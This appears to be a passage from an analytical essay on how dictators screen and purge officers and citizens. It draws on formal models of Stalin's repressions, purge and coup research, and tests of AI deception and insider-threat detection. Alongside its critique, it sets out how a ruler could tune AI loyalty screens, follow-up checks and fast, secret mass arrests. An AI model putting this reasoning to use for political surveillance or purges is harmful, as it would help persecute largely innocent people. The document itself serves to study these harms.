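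The ruler then eliminates a share m of the population, drawn from the people labelled as enemies. (Eliminating means killing, imprisoning or exiling.) Only a fraction q of those people really are enemies, where q is the precision of the labels, so he removes qm enemies. That leaves a − qm enemies in a population that has shrunk to 1 − m. He wants the remaining share of enemies to be exactly t:

(a − qm) / (1 − m) = t

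Solving for m gives

m = (a − t) / (q − t)

The numerator is how far the share of enemies in the population exceeds the ruler's limit, t, and the denominator is how far their share of the police list, q, exceeds that limit. If the list is bad, q is close to t, so the denominator is small and he has to eliminate a great many people to get down to the limit.

Suppose 5% of the population are enemies and the ruler can survive 3%. The table gives the result per 1,000 citizens, 50 of whom are enemies.

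| Accuracy of the labels | People labelled as enemies | People eliminated | Real enemies among them | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 320 | 252 | 28 | 224 |
| 90% | 140 | 69 | 22 | 47 |
| 99% | 59 | 25 | 21 | 4 |

With labels that are 70% accurate, the ruler eliminates about 25% of the population, five times as many people as there are enemies. He knows that most of them are innocent, but in this model the purge is still his best choice if he has decided to repress. He has to catch 28 enemies, rather than the 20 that might seem enough, because removing innocent people shrinks the population and so raises the remaining enemies' share of it. With 90% accuracy he eliminates 6.9% of the population, and with 99% accuracy 2.5%.

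### Fewer victims in each campaign, and more campaigns

In the model, better information leads to fewer innocent victims in each campaign, and the table shows hardly any at 99% accuracy. Someone who worries mainly about false positives might take this as good news about accurate loyalty screens.

The model also makes a much less comforting prediction, that better information will lead some rulers to choose repression when they would otherwise have chosen elections. A ruler who holds elections moves his policies towards what voters want and hopes to win, and what he gains from this doesn't depend on how good his police are. His losses from repression do, because he loses at least the labour of every person he eliminates. Better information lets him eliminate fewer people, so he loses less by choosing repression.

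Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose that in the same country, where 5% are enemies and the ruler can survive 3%, he would eliminate up to 100 people in every 1,000 to avoid elections. If his police are 70% accurate, he would have to eliminate 252, so he holds elections and nobody dies. At about 85% accuracy the number falls to 100, and he starts a purge that kills about 77 innocent people in every 1,000. The purge kills 47 innocent people at 90% accuracy, compared with none at 70%, and 4 at 99%.

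The same thing may happen in an officer corps. A ruler who can't tell which officers oppose him has to keep all of them content, with pay or a share of power, and he may stop once he can pick out the ones he fears. Gregory and colleagues didn't model this, and bribing officers differs from holding elections in many ways. But the argument requires only that better screening doesn't make the alternative to a purge easier, and that seems likely to hold here.

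### How well the model fits the Soviet record

Gregory and colleagues compare their model with three campaigns. The first targeted richer peasants in 1930–32. The second, the "mass operations" of 1937–38, targeted former peasants, criminals and a vague class of "anti-Soviet elements". The third targeted ethnic minorities whom Stalin suspected of spying.

Some of the Soviet record fits this view. In 1930, officials could recognise a rich peasant by his land and livestock, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, complained when they seized poorer peasants by mistake. In 1937, almost anyone could be treated as an enemy, relatives of the arrested protested in vain, and there were many more victims.

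The NKVD had far more data in 1937 than its predecessor had in 1930. It received reports from about 500,000 informants, and by the end of the decade 50 million people carried internal passports that recorded their class and nationality. Gregory and colleagues nevertheless judge that its information was worse. Nobody had defined the target clearly, many denunciations settled private scores, and some officers chose victims to get their apartments. Interrogators also tortured people until they named friends and acquaintances.

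Nobody measured a, t or the accuracy of the labels. Gregory and colleagues estimate them from the history, and at one point their reasoning is circular. They take the large execution and prison quotas of 1937 as a sign of how many enemies Stalin thought he had, and then use the number of enemies to explain why the campaign was so large. With only three campaigns and three quantities to adjust, the model could fit almost any pattern. Gregory and colleagues acknowledge this, and Sonin (2008) writes in *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns* that they are "unable to 'prove'" the model and can only show that it is consistent with the facts.

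One of the model's predictions can be checked against reported conviction rates, and it fits them badly. In a variant of the model, the police arrest people at random and convict those they judge to be enemies. The paper reports that about a third of the people arrested in 1930 were executed or imprisoned, compared with 85% of those arrested in 1937. Gregory and colleagues treat the rise as support because convictions in the model increase when there are more enemies and worse information. With 5% enemies and 70% accuracy, the model gives a conviction rate of 32%, close to the 1930 figure.

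But the model can't produce an 85% conviction rate. It assumes that enemies are a minority and that the labels are better than a coin toss, which keeps the rate below 50%. So either the arrests in 1937 were far from random, or the verdicts did little more than confirm them. The second seems more likely. Mironov testified that Yezhov had told him to imprison people first and later drop the cases that lacked evidence, and with 85% convicted, his officers can't have dropped many.

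The campaign against minorities raises a similar doubt. Gregory and colleagues rate its information as "extremely high quality", because the police could look up anyone's nationality. But they report that in the Perm region the NKVD arrested 4,142 people in its operation against Germans, and only 390 of them were German. Good records didn't prevent wrongful arrests when the police cared more about making arrests than about finding Germans.

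Research on Soviet radio suggests the same. *Transmitting Terror* finds that places with better radio coverage had more repression and more innocent victims. It measures innocent victims by counting people released at sentencing and people whose sentences were later reversed. The broadcasts may have made officials and neighbours more zealous, but they didn't identify enemies for the police. The model leaves out zeal because it assumes that the police do exactly what the ruler wants.

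### When the ruler fears a handful of plotters

The paper also studies the wrong group for loyalty screening. Gregory and colleagues deliberately leave out Stalin's purge of his political rivals and study only the mass repression of ordinary citizens. In their model the danger is a revolt by a sizeable share of the population. An officer corps can bring down a ruler with far fewer people, so the share of enemies he can survive may be tiny.

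When t is small, the formula can give a result that is impossible to carry out. Suppose again that 5% are enemies and the labels are 70% accurate, but that the ruler can survive only 1%. Under the formula, he should eliminate 40% of the population. But the police have labelled only 32% as enemies, and once he has eliminated all of those, the labels can't help him choose anyone else. In a population of 1,000, he would be left with 15 enemies among 680 people, or 2.2%, which is more than twice the share he can survive.

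To get down to 1%, he would need labels that are about 84% accurate, and even then he would have to eliminate everyone on the list, 19% of the population. So a ruler who is willing to purge any number of innocent people can still fail if his information is poor, because he will miss the enemies whom the police labelled as passive.

The same problem appears in the army of 100,000 officers, where the screen with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate left ten plotters in place. Ten may be too few to stage a coup, or may be enough if they include the commander of the palace guard. To leave only one, the ruler would have to lower the cutoff until it flagged about 27% of his loyal officers, or more than 27,000 people. At that point he is limited by the number of officers he can spare, whether or not he cares that they are innocent.

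Gregory and colleagues admit that their model also leaves out how eliminations affect the people who remain, and that they could either frighten potential enemies or provoke them. They think Stalin's secrecy about his campaigns suggests that he worried about provoking them. He would have had reason to worry, because in the army of 100,000, a purge that removes 90 plotters gains the ruler nothing if it turns 90 of the 94,915 remaining officers, fewer than one in a thousand, against him.

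## The view that wrongful purges cost the ruler

Whether a purge turns the remaining officers against the ruler depends partly on what they expect to gain by staying loyal. Some of the 94,915 who remain will have seen colleagues they knew to be loyal lose their posts, and may wonder whether their own loyalty protects them. If they decide it doesn't, the purge can hurt even a ruler who cares nothing for the victims.

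### Loyal officers need a reason to stay loyal

Suppose the ruler punishes everyone the screen flags. Let P be what an officer loses if the ruler punishes him, which might be his career, his freedom or his life. If he is disloyal, the screen flags him with probability s (its sensitivity), so he expects to lose sP. If he is loyal, it flags him with probability f (its false positive rate), so he expects to lose fP anyway. The threat discourages disloyalty only by the difference:

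deterrent = (s − f) × P

An official offered a place in a coup should refuse if it is worth less to him than (s − f)P, where s is the screening's sensitivity, f is its false positive rate and P is the punishment. At 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives, the deterrent is 85% of the punishment. An extra percentage point of false positives weakens it as much as a lost point of sensitivity. Economists who study courts, including Ivan Png, Louis Kaplow, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, have made the same point about crime, that convicting innocent people weakens the incentive to obey the law just as acquitting guilty people does.

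The base rate doesn't appear in this formula. With one plotter per 1,000 officers, 98% of the people this screen flags are loyal, but it still provides 85% of the deterrence that a perfect screen would. So low precision alone doesn't ruin the officers' incentives, but a high false positive rate does, and a ruler who keeps lowering the cutoff to catch the last few plotters will end up with one. The table uses the same software and bell-curve scores as the example of 100,000 officers.

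| Loyal officers flagged | Plotters flagged | Deterrent, as a share of the punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43% | 43% |
| 1% | 73% | 72% |
| 5% | 90% | 85% |
| 20% | 98% | 78% |
| 40% | 99.6% | 60% |

The deterrent is strongest, at about 86%, when the screen flags around 7% of loyal officers. Flagging more than that catches a few more plotters but gives everyone else less reason not to plot. At 40%, the ruler would need a punishment about 1.4 times as severe to deter plotting as well as he did at 5%, and if he already executes the people he purges, he may have no harsher punishment available.

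Loyalty also makes much less difference for some officers than these averages suggest. A major whose brother has fled abroad might be flagged 70% of the time if he is loyal and 95% of the time if he isn't, so his deterrent is only 25% of the punishment. A screen that predicts future disloyalty from family, home region or missed promotions will produce many such cases, because officers can't change those things by behaving well.

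The officers' beliefs about s and f also matter, and those beliefs may be far from the truth. A ruler who hides how the screen works makes it harder for plotters to evade, but leaves loyal officers unsure what would keep them safe.

### A model of mass purges

A purge also changes who holds the posts. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) models this with one ruler and a very large number of subordinates, such as party members or state employees. Loyal subordinates share the ruler's aims and so gain more from doing their jobs well. The others are opportunists or hidden opponents. This definition of disloyalty is much broader than plotting a coup, so the disloyal can be a majority. Each subordinate knows which type he is, but the ruler doesn't.

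The ruler first commits to a level of violence, L, the harm that purged people suffer on top of losing their posts. Each subordinate then decides how hard to work on a project, and his effort sets the chance that it succeeds. The ruler sees which projects succeeded but not how hard anyone worked. He then decides how many people to remove, and each removal reduces his payoff more than the last. New people from a replacement pool fill the empty posts, and everyone works for one more period, with no purge at the end. Loyal people work harder in that period, so the ruler wants as many of them as possible.

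In the basic version, the replacements are no more or less loyal on average than the people already in post. The ruler then removes only people whose projects failed, because success is a sign of loyalty. It is an unreliable sign, so some loyal people fail and lose their posts, and some disloyal people succeed and keep theirs. A subordinate's effort is

effort = v + κ(V + L)

where v is what he gains from a successful project, κ is the share of failures that the ruler removes, and V is the value of still having his post in the next period. The second term is the deterrence formula again, with failure in place of disloyalty. The punishment is V + L. Anyone who succeeds is safe, so there is nothing to subtract from κ.

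More violence always makes people work harder, because it makes failure worse for everyone. Its effect on who keeps their post is more complicated. When violence is low, the ruler leaves some people who fail in their posts because removing them isn't worth the trouble. As violence rises, fewer people fail, and those who do are more likely to be disloyal. This gives the ruler more reason to remove them, so he removes a larger share, which frightens everyone into working even harder. Montagnes and Wolton call this feedback the "pool makeup effect".

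The feedback stops once the ruler removes everyone who fails. Beyond that point, extra violence raises everyone's effort equally, so more disloyal people succeed and keep their posts, and fewer posts open up for replacements.

A worked example shows the change. Take 900 subordinates, 300 of them loyal, and a replacement pool that is also one third loyal. A successful project is worth 0.25 to a loyal person and nothing to anyone else. (I.e. the values that Montagnes and Wolton use in their own illustrations. The example also assumes no other privileges, a discount factor of 0.9 and a marginal cost of purging of 0.076 times the share removed.)

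| Violence, L | Projects that succeed | People removed | Loyal people among them | Loyal people after the purge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96 | 170 | 46 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 534 | 366 | 66 | 356 |
| 0.7 | 714 | 186 | 6 | 356 |

Raising violence from 0.1 to 0.5 gives the ruler 45 more loyal people, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 gives him 180 more successful projects but no more loyal people. The number of loyal people stays exactly the same in this second range only because the assumptions are simple. If the replacements are better than the people they replace, extra violence in this range usually makes selection worse, because frightened incumbents keep posts that better people would have filled.

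If the replacements are good enough and violence is easy enough to use, the ruler will start to remove successful people too. Effort then becomes (1 − κₛ)(v + V + L), where κₛ is the chance of losing one's post despite succeeding. The false positive problem here is that every rise in κₛ makes good work less worthwhile. More violence still raises effort in this kind of purge, but by less than before, and the ruler generally ends up with fewer loyal subordinates.

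Montagnes and Wolton quote Stalin's remark that "saboteurs disguise themselves by over-fulfilling the plan", which shows why hidden enemies are hard to find. They conclude that the Great Terror may have helped raise output but was badly suited to finding such enemies, which Molotov said was its purpose.

An AI loyalty screen would read messages and contacts instead of project results, but officers can change those too. Plotters will take more care over what they write and whom they meet when the punishment is harsher, so raising the punishment may lower the screen's sensitivity. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60% while the false positive rate stayed at 5%, the screen would miss 40 of the 100 plotters, and the deterrent would shrink to 55% of the punishment.

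### When detection works too well

Better detection can leave a ruler with worse subordinates. *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?* (Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, 2025) extends this kind of model to subordinates who can be honest or corrupt as well as loyal or disloyal. In the model, if the ruler can detect embezzlement so easily that nobody embezzles during the campaign, a mass purge always increases the share of corrupt subordinates.

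When everyone behaves honestly during an anti-corruption campaign, the ruler can't tell who is corrupt and has to choose whom to purge by some other sign. Corrupt officials plausibly value their posts more than honest ones do, because they expect to steal again later, and so work harder to keep them. Wolton and colleagues find that the campaign turns into a purge of the disloyal, and they use their model to reinterpret Xi Jinping's purge of the Chinese Communist Party.

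A loyalty screen can be excellent at detecting disloyal acts without identifying the people who would otherwise commit them. If officers know that the software will catch any disloyal message, nobody sends one, and the ruler learns little about who would join a coup. He still benefits somewhat, because officers who dare not write to each other will find it harder to plot.

Purges may also make an administration less effective. *The accountability dilemma in mass purges* (2026), another theoretical paper, starts from the observation that anti-corruption campaigns in China and Vietnam often led to bureaucratic inefficiency and economic decline instead of the better government people expected.

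### Officers who expect to be removed

The danger to the ruler is greatest when officers think that he is about to remove them. Suppose an officer believes there is a chance u that he will be purged if he does nothing, so he expects to lose uP. If he joins a plot, it succeeds with probability c and he gains G. Otherwise it fails and he loses D. Joining is the better choice when cG − (1 − c)D is greater than −uP, which is the same as

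c > (D − uP) / (D + G)

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success at which he should join the plot. The table shows this chance if he values the loss from a failed plot at 100 and the gain from a successful one at 20.

| Chance he expects to be purged | Purge means dismissal (P = 10) | Purge means prison (P = 50) | Purge means death (P = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
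| 40% | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 100% | 75% | 42% | 0% |

A loyal officer who knows only that the screen flags 5% of people like him has little reason to plot, whatever the punishment. If he learns that his name is on the list and that the people on it will die, he should join any plot that has a chance of succeeding. The 40% row shows that keeping the names secret isn't enough if the purge is very large, because officers can work out that they are at serious risk without seeing the list.

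Nearly everyone on the list for the army of 100,000 is loyal. If the list leaks before the arrests, up to 4,995 people who were no danger to the ruler could become his enemies, and they have weapons and soldiers. Severe punishment deters officers who feel safe, but it can drive more of the flagged officers to revolt.

This is why secrecy and speed are valuable to a ruler, who wants to arrest everyone on the list before any of them can talk to each other. Software could help, because a few technicians can score the whole corps without thousands of informers and clerks knowing that a purge is coming. But soldiers or police still have to make 5,085 arrests at nearly the same time, and some of the people he would normally order to make them may be on the list.

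The ruler could also make removal less frightening, for example by retiring people on a full pension, but this leaves them free to act against him. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* warns that purged members of the elite who escape prison "may return to plague the leader". It describes a middle course in Saudi Arabia, where the authorities arrested the former crown prince Mohammed bin Nayef in March 2020 and charged him with treason, but in a way that avoided provoking other royals to retaliate.

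### Coups that followed a dismissal

Such revolts have happened. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, describes how Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours the army had taken over the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. In Uganda in 1971, Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote after Obote tried to weaken him. In Guinea-Bissau in 1998, the military chief Ansumane Mané rebelled promptly after President Vieira dismissed him.

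In all three cases the ruler was trying to get rid of one powerful man who already had followers, so the cases don't show how thousands of wrongly flagged majors would behave. The majors would have more trouble organising than an army chief, but there would be a lot more of them.

Press accounts often explain the failed Turkish coup of July 2016 as a response to a coming purge. The council that decides senior military promotions and dismissals was due to meet within weeks, and officers linked to the preacher Fethullah Gülen reportedly expected it to remove them. The timing fits the inequality, but the plotters' motives are disputed, so the case is weak evidence that the expected purge triggered or hastened the coup.

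### Do purges raise the risk of a coup?

Sudduth argues that rulers know about this danger and time their purges accordingly. In her model, a group of officers compares its chance of carrying out a coup now with its chance later, after a purge has weakened it. Suppose the officers have a 20% chance now but expect it to recover to 40% by next year. The ruler can halve their future chance to 20% with a purge, and they will accept it because striking now is no better than waiting. If they instead had a 40% chance now and expected 20% later, they would strike at once even without a purge, and a purge would give them another reason to.

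So a ruler should purge when a coup is unlikely to succeed, even though he most wants to purge when one is likely to succeed. For example, a coup is unlikely to succeed just after he has seized power in one himself, because his success has shown other officers that enough of the army is on his side.

Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders who took power by coup were less likely than others to lose it by coup in roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge the military in roughly their first six. Leaders in general were also more likely to purge when the estimated risk of a coup was below its usual level for their country. These findings are about when rulers purge, and don't directly show how purges affect the risk of a coup. But because rulers tend to avoid purges at dangerous moments, a simple comparison could make purges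 look safer than they are.

In *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, Bove and Rivera (2015) studied 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004, which had 134 successful coups between them. They found that coups were more likely where there were more purges, even after controlling for income, growth, protests, past coups and military spending.

This evidence has several limits. The purge data come from New York Times reports and count the jailing or execution of opponents outside the regime as well as insiders. The study leaves out failed coups, so it can't show whether purges provoke more attempts. The main result compares purges and coups in the same year, so some of the purges may have come after the coup. Bove and Rivera checked for this and found no sign that coups led to purges, but Sudduth, using data only on military purges, found that new rulers often purge after a coup.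 When Bove and Rivera used purges from the year before instead, the effect was not quite statistically significant, although purges from two and three years before had a significant effect.

On average, purges seem more likely than not to raise the risk of a coup, but the evidence is not strong. *Purging Militaries*, which introduces a dataset of 1,007 military purges in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005, notes that scholars have rarely studied the causes and consequences of these purges because they lacked systematic data. None of these studies separates purges of disloyal people from purges of loyal ones, so they can't measure how much false positives harm a ruler.

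### Plentiful replacements and obedience from fear

One defense of wrongful purges is that a ruler doesn't need to keep good people if he can easily replace them. In the 1930s, Stalin had hundreds of thousands of recent graduates from his schools. Montagnes and Wolton note that these graduates were the main beneficiaries of the purges and were more loyal to him than their predecessors. In their model, good replacements make it worthwhile to remove even successful people. But a ruler will probably use up the best candidates first. When Montagnes and Wolton assume that replacements get worse as the purge grows, this limits the purge's size in the same way as a rising cost of removal.

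Having plenty of replacements doesn't remove the risk of revolt either, because people on the purge list care about what will happen to them, not how good their successors will be.

The other reply is that a ruler doesn't need loyalty if people fear him enough to obey. Montagnes and Wolton retell a story that circulated among party members in Moscow in 1931. Genrikh Yagoda, a senior secret policeman, supposedly asked Stalin whether he would rather have people loyal from conviction or from fear. Stalin chose fear, "Because convictions can change: fear remains." Nobody knows whether the conversation took place, but the model partly supports Stalin's claim, since violence makes the disloyal work hard too. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing powerful officers could also discourage unrest outside the regime by showing opponents what it can do.

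But frightened people do whatever makes them look loyal, which isn't always what the ruler needs. In *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, He and Wu (2025) compared about 1,400 Chinese counties after Mao's 1957 campaign against "rightists". Where the campaign had claimed more victims, officials were more likely to exaggerate their harvests and took too much grain from farmers. So fear made officials work hard for Mao, but it also left him with false information about how much food there was.

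Fear also weakens when officers think the ruler might fall, because a ruler who has lost power can't punish anyone. With a screen that has 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives, disloyalty raises an officer's chance of being punished by 85 percentage points. If officers give the ruler a 50% chance of surviving the week, that increase drops to about 43 points. The Romanian soldiers who stopped shooting at crowds in December 1989 had much less to fear from Ceauşescu than they had a week earlier. Officers who support the ruler out of conviction have a reason to obey even when he might fall, and a purge that removes thousands of loyal officers leaves fewer of them.

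## How rare disloyalty is, and whether better AI would find it

If Ceauşescu had screened the Romanian army for plotters a month before it stopped obeying him, even a perfect screen would have cleared nearly all the soldiers. He needed to know who would refuse to fire on a crowd, and those soldiers probably far outnumbered the plotters. The example of 100,000 officers assumed a base rate of 0.1% for people who would join a plot, but other kinds of disloyalty have very different base rates.

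### How common each kind of disloyalty is

The most common kind of disloyalty is probably private discontent, in people who dislike the ruler but do nothing about it. Survey researchers can estimate how widespread it is with a list experiment, in which they randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees a few harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as a declaration of support for the ruling party. Respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones, so nobody has to reveal their own view. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, then about 60% of people support the party.

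In China, list experiments find much less support for the government than direct questions do. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports approval of the Communist Party above 90% in direct questioning and between 50% and 70% in list experiments, and treats the lower range as an upper bound on actual support. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, collects other list experiments that put support for, or trust in, the country's leaders or government at 62% to 77%. So perhaps a quarter to a half of Chinese citizens do not express support when nobody can trace their answer. Some of them will be indifferent rather than hostile, and officers, whom the party selects partly for loyalty, may well be more content than the public.

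A ruler could run a list experiment in his own army. If the officers believed their answers were anonymous, he would learn roughly how many were discontented, but not which ones.

Unwillingness to defend the ruler in a crisis can be even more common. During the mass protests in Algeria in 2019, researchers recruited soldiers for a survey through Facebook advertisements. According to Brookings' *Surveying protesters and the military amid Algeria’s uprising*, 80% of the lower ranks and 60% of senior officers in the survey supported the protests. The respondents may not have been typical of the army, but the army did behave much as their answers suggest. *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023), which draws on 2,235 people who said they belonged to the military, contrasts the army's restraint in 2019–20 with its violent repression of protests in 1988. Grewal attributes the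 restraint to the protesters' nonviolence and their fraternising with soldiers, which no screen could have found in an officer's file the year before.

An officer's loyalty can also depend on who is protesting. Good Authority describes a survey in Tunisia, where many protests begin in the poorer interior. Officers from the interior were almost twice as likely as officers from the coast to side with the protesters. Home region would have helped predict loyalty there, but if people from the coast had been protesting, officers from the coast might have been more likely to side with them. An officer's messages from ten quiet years contain little evidence about whether he would fire on a crowd from his own town, and he may not know himself.

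The number of officers who would join a plot if asked is harder to establish. Few would answer a survey about this truthfully. The number also depends on the plot's prospects, since an officer who would refuse a plot with an even chance of success may join one that is already winning. It is at least the number of active plotters and probably less than the number of discontented officers, which leaves a very wide range.

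Turkey's General Staff said 8,651 soldiers, or 1.5% of the armed forces, took part in the July 2016 coup attempt, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey’s coup attempt*. Bianet gives the total strength at the time as 570,111. The count includes 1,676 privates and 1,214 military students, some of whom may have followed orders without knowing their purpose. Without those two groups, the share is about 1%. A screen would have had to find the people who knew of the plan weeks ahead, and there were presumably even fewer of them.

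Spying seems to be rarer than any of these. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, or 0.001%. Even if the FBI missed nine others, the base rate would be only 0.01%. Leaking secrets is probably far more common than spying, so an agency's base rate depends heavily on what it tests for.

### What one screen would do with each kind

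The table shows the results of screening 100,000 officers at four base rates of disloyalty, assuming 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. The descriptions are rough, and the row for a 5% base rate is a guess.

| Disloyal share | What it might describe | Officers flagged | Disloyal among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Private discontent | 30,500 | 27,000 | 89% |
| 5% | Readiness to join a plot | 9,250 | 4,500 | 49% |
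| 1% | Taking part in a coup | 5,850 | 900 | 15% |
| 0.1% | Plotting in advance | 5,085 | 90 | 1.8% |

The screen's flags are most accurate where disloyalty is too common to purge. In the top row, nearly nine flags in ten are correct, but a ruler worried about false positives still can't use the list, because no army can dismiss 30% of its officers at once. If 60% of his senior officers would side with protesters, as in the Algerian survey, 96% of flags would be correct, but the screen would flag more than half of the senior command.

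The screen's high precision is also for the wrong target. Suppose that 30% of officers are discontented, that all 100 plotters are among them, and that the screen detects discontent. If plotters are as easy to spot as other discontented officers, it flags 90 of them in a list of 30,500 names. On that list, 89% of officers are discontented and 0.3% are plotters. A flagged officer is only three times as likely to be a plotter as someone picked at random, compared with nearly 18 times for a screen that detects plotters directly. This matters for AI because complaints leave far more traces in an officer's messages than plotting does, and software will tend to find whatever leaves traces.

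A purge can also raise the base rate of disloyalty, because some of the officers who keep their posts may turn against the ruler. If removing 5,085 officers turned 1% of the remaining 94,915 into plotters, a new screen of the same quality would flag about 860 plotters and 4,700 loyal officers. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would rise from 1.8% to nearly 16%. Someone who looked only at precision would think the software had improved, but precision would have risen only because the ruler had about ten times as many plotters as before the purge.

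### Testing flagged officers again

Doctors usually follow a positive result from a cheap test with another test, and a security service can do the same with the 5,085 flagged officers. Suppose the second test also has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, and that its errors are independent of the first test's. A loyal officer whom the first test wrongly flagged is then no more likely than any other loyal officer to fail the second.

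The follow-up flags 81 of the 90 plotters and about 250 of the 4,995 loyal officers, which raises precision from 1.8% to about 24%. A third independent test raises it to about 85%. Each failed test multiplies the odds that an officer is a plotter by 18, so three failed tests raise the odds from 1:999 to nearly 6:1. But each test misses a tenth of the remaining plotters, so all three together catch only 73% of them.

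Running more tests doesn't help if they all make the same errors. A major whose brother fled abroad will be flagged by any test that considers his family, however many times the security service runs it. Real tests would probably share some errors, and even a small overlap would spoil the result. The last two columns of the table assume that the same 1% of loyal officers fail every test and that the remaining errors are independent.

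| Tests an officer has failed | Plotters | Loyal officers, independent errors | Precision | Loyal officers if 1% always fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81 | 250 | 24% | 1,160 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 73 | 12 | 85% | 1,005 | 6.8% |

With 999 loyal officers who always fail, the third test barely helps, and a fourth would reduce precision because it would miss more plotters while clearing almost no loyal officers. The point at which more testing stops helping depends on how many innocent people would fail every test, and the ruler has no way to count them.

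Follow-up also lets a ruler start with a looser screen. At the cutoff that flags 20% of loyal officers, the software catches 98 plotters. An independent follow-up with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would leave 88 plotters and about 1,000 loyal officers flagged. The original single test flagged 90 plotters and 4,995 loyal officers, so the ruler would catch almost as many plotters with about a fifth of the false positives.

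Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even better AI can't remove this problem. They say that small error rates become a political liability if officials act on every alert, and that if people check the alerts first, "analysts triage endlessly" and the system loses its speed. They add that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is right about a single score of fixed quality, but independent follow-up tests do change the result. Security services haven't run such tests on everyone mainly because investigators are expensive.

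AI agents, meaning language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as search and messaging, could greatly reduce the staff time needed to check these files. Given the alert about a colonel who met a dismissed general, an agent could check whether the two served together, whether their wives are sisters, whether the colonel had declared the meeting, and who else was there. If agents left one day of work per file for a person, about 20 people could check all 5,085 files in a year, instead of 424.

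But an agent that rereads the messages that caused the alert will tend to repeat the mistake. It needs fresh evidence, and questioning the officer may not provide much. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reviews decades of research in which people were poor at telling lies from truth, and professional experience, such as police work, did not significantly help. If an interviewer who is right 55% of the time judges the officer guilty, the odds of guilt rise by a factor of about 1.2, rather than the 18 assumed above. Checking a claim against a hotel bill or a leave record should work better than judging how the officer sounds, and agents would be well suited to this.

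### Screening the same people every year

Software can also rescore everyone each year, or each day. This catches people who become disloyal after the first screen, but every round gives loyal officers another chance to fail. If errors are independent from one screen to the next, a loyal officer who faces a 5% risk at each yearly screen has a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in ten years (1 − 0.95^10). With monthly screens at the same error rate, the risk would reach 46% in a single year.

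A ruler who purged everyone on each annual list and refilled the posts would dismiss about 5,000 officers a year. Over a decade, the dismissals would equal about half the size of his officer corps. To keep a loyal officer's risk of being purged within ten years at 5%, he would need an annual false positive rate of about 0.5%.

Independent errors reduce wrongful purges when an officer must fail every test before the ruler acts, but increase them when failing any one test is enough. If the model makes the same errors every year, repeated screening flags the same 5% of loyal officers each time. Software updates can therefore add to the wrongful purges when one failure is enough, because a new version may make different mistakes and flag some loyal officers whom the old one cleared.

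The ruler could wait to act until an officer has failed twice. Only about 9% of loyal officers would fail two or more of ten independent annual tests. But officers who start plotting in March and strike in July may be screened only once in that time, or not at all.

### How accurate the software is in tests

The 90% and 5% are invented. Researchers have measured how well software detects lies and insider threats (employees who steal from or sabotage their own organisation), but hardly ever at a base rate like 0.1%.

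The largest body of evidence is on lies in written or transcribed statements. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled 3,653 models from 25 years of research. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to a test in which half of the statements are lies. When 90% of statements were of one kind, the models averaged 83.6%, which is worse than the 90% that software would get by always guessing the more common kind.

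Large language models did slightly worse in this analysis than much simpler statistical models. Loconte and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers mostly just prompted the large language models but trained the other models for the task. Transformer models that researchers trained on examples of lies did 3.5 percentage points better than the simple models. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the analysis doesn't cover the newest models.

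Later studies found little improvement in accuracy. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that language models given simple prompts tended to call statements truthful, and that larger models such as GPT-4o were not notably more accurate. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave models psychological theories of how liars talk, and they were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people are. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% depending on the theory, but the share of statements judged truthful ranged from 32% to 88%. Changing the theory mostly changed how readily the models called a statement truthful, not how well they told truth from lies. A ruler using such a system could make the list of suspects much longer or shorter by changing the prompt, without making it much more reliable.

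Software that is 74.4% accurate on one statement could infer more about an officer from the thousands of messages he writes. If it is equally accurate on lies and true statements, a flag multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by about 2.9. Seven independent flags would turn odds of 1 to 999 into better than even. Again, though, the flags wouldn't be independent, since an awkward writer is awkward in every message. A careful plotter may also write nothing false, because he doesn't discuss the plot.

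Tests of insider-threat detection are closer to loyalty screening, and their results look better. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) gave two language models 385 synthetic log records, four of which showed an insider threat, a base rate of 1%. Both models found all four. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 44.5% of the harmless records, so only 2.3% of its alerts were correct, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly flagged just over 10%. Four threats are too few to measure sensitivity well, because a model that catches 80% of threats would catch all four 41% of the time.

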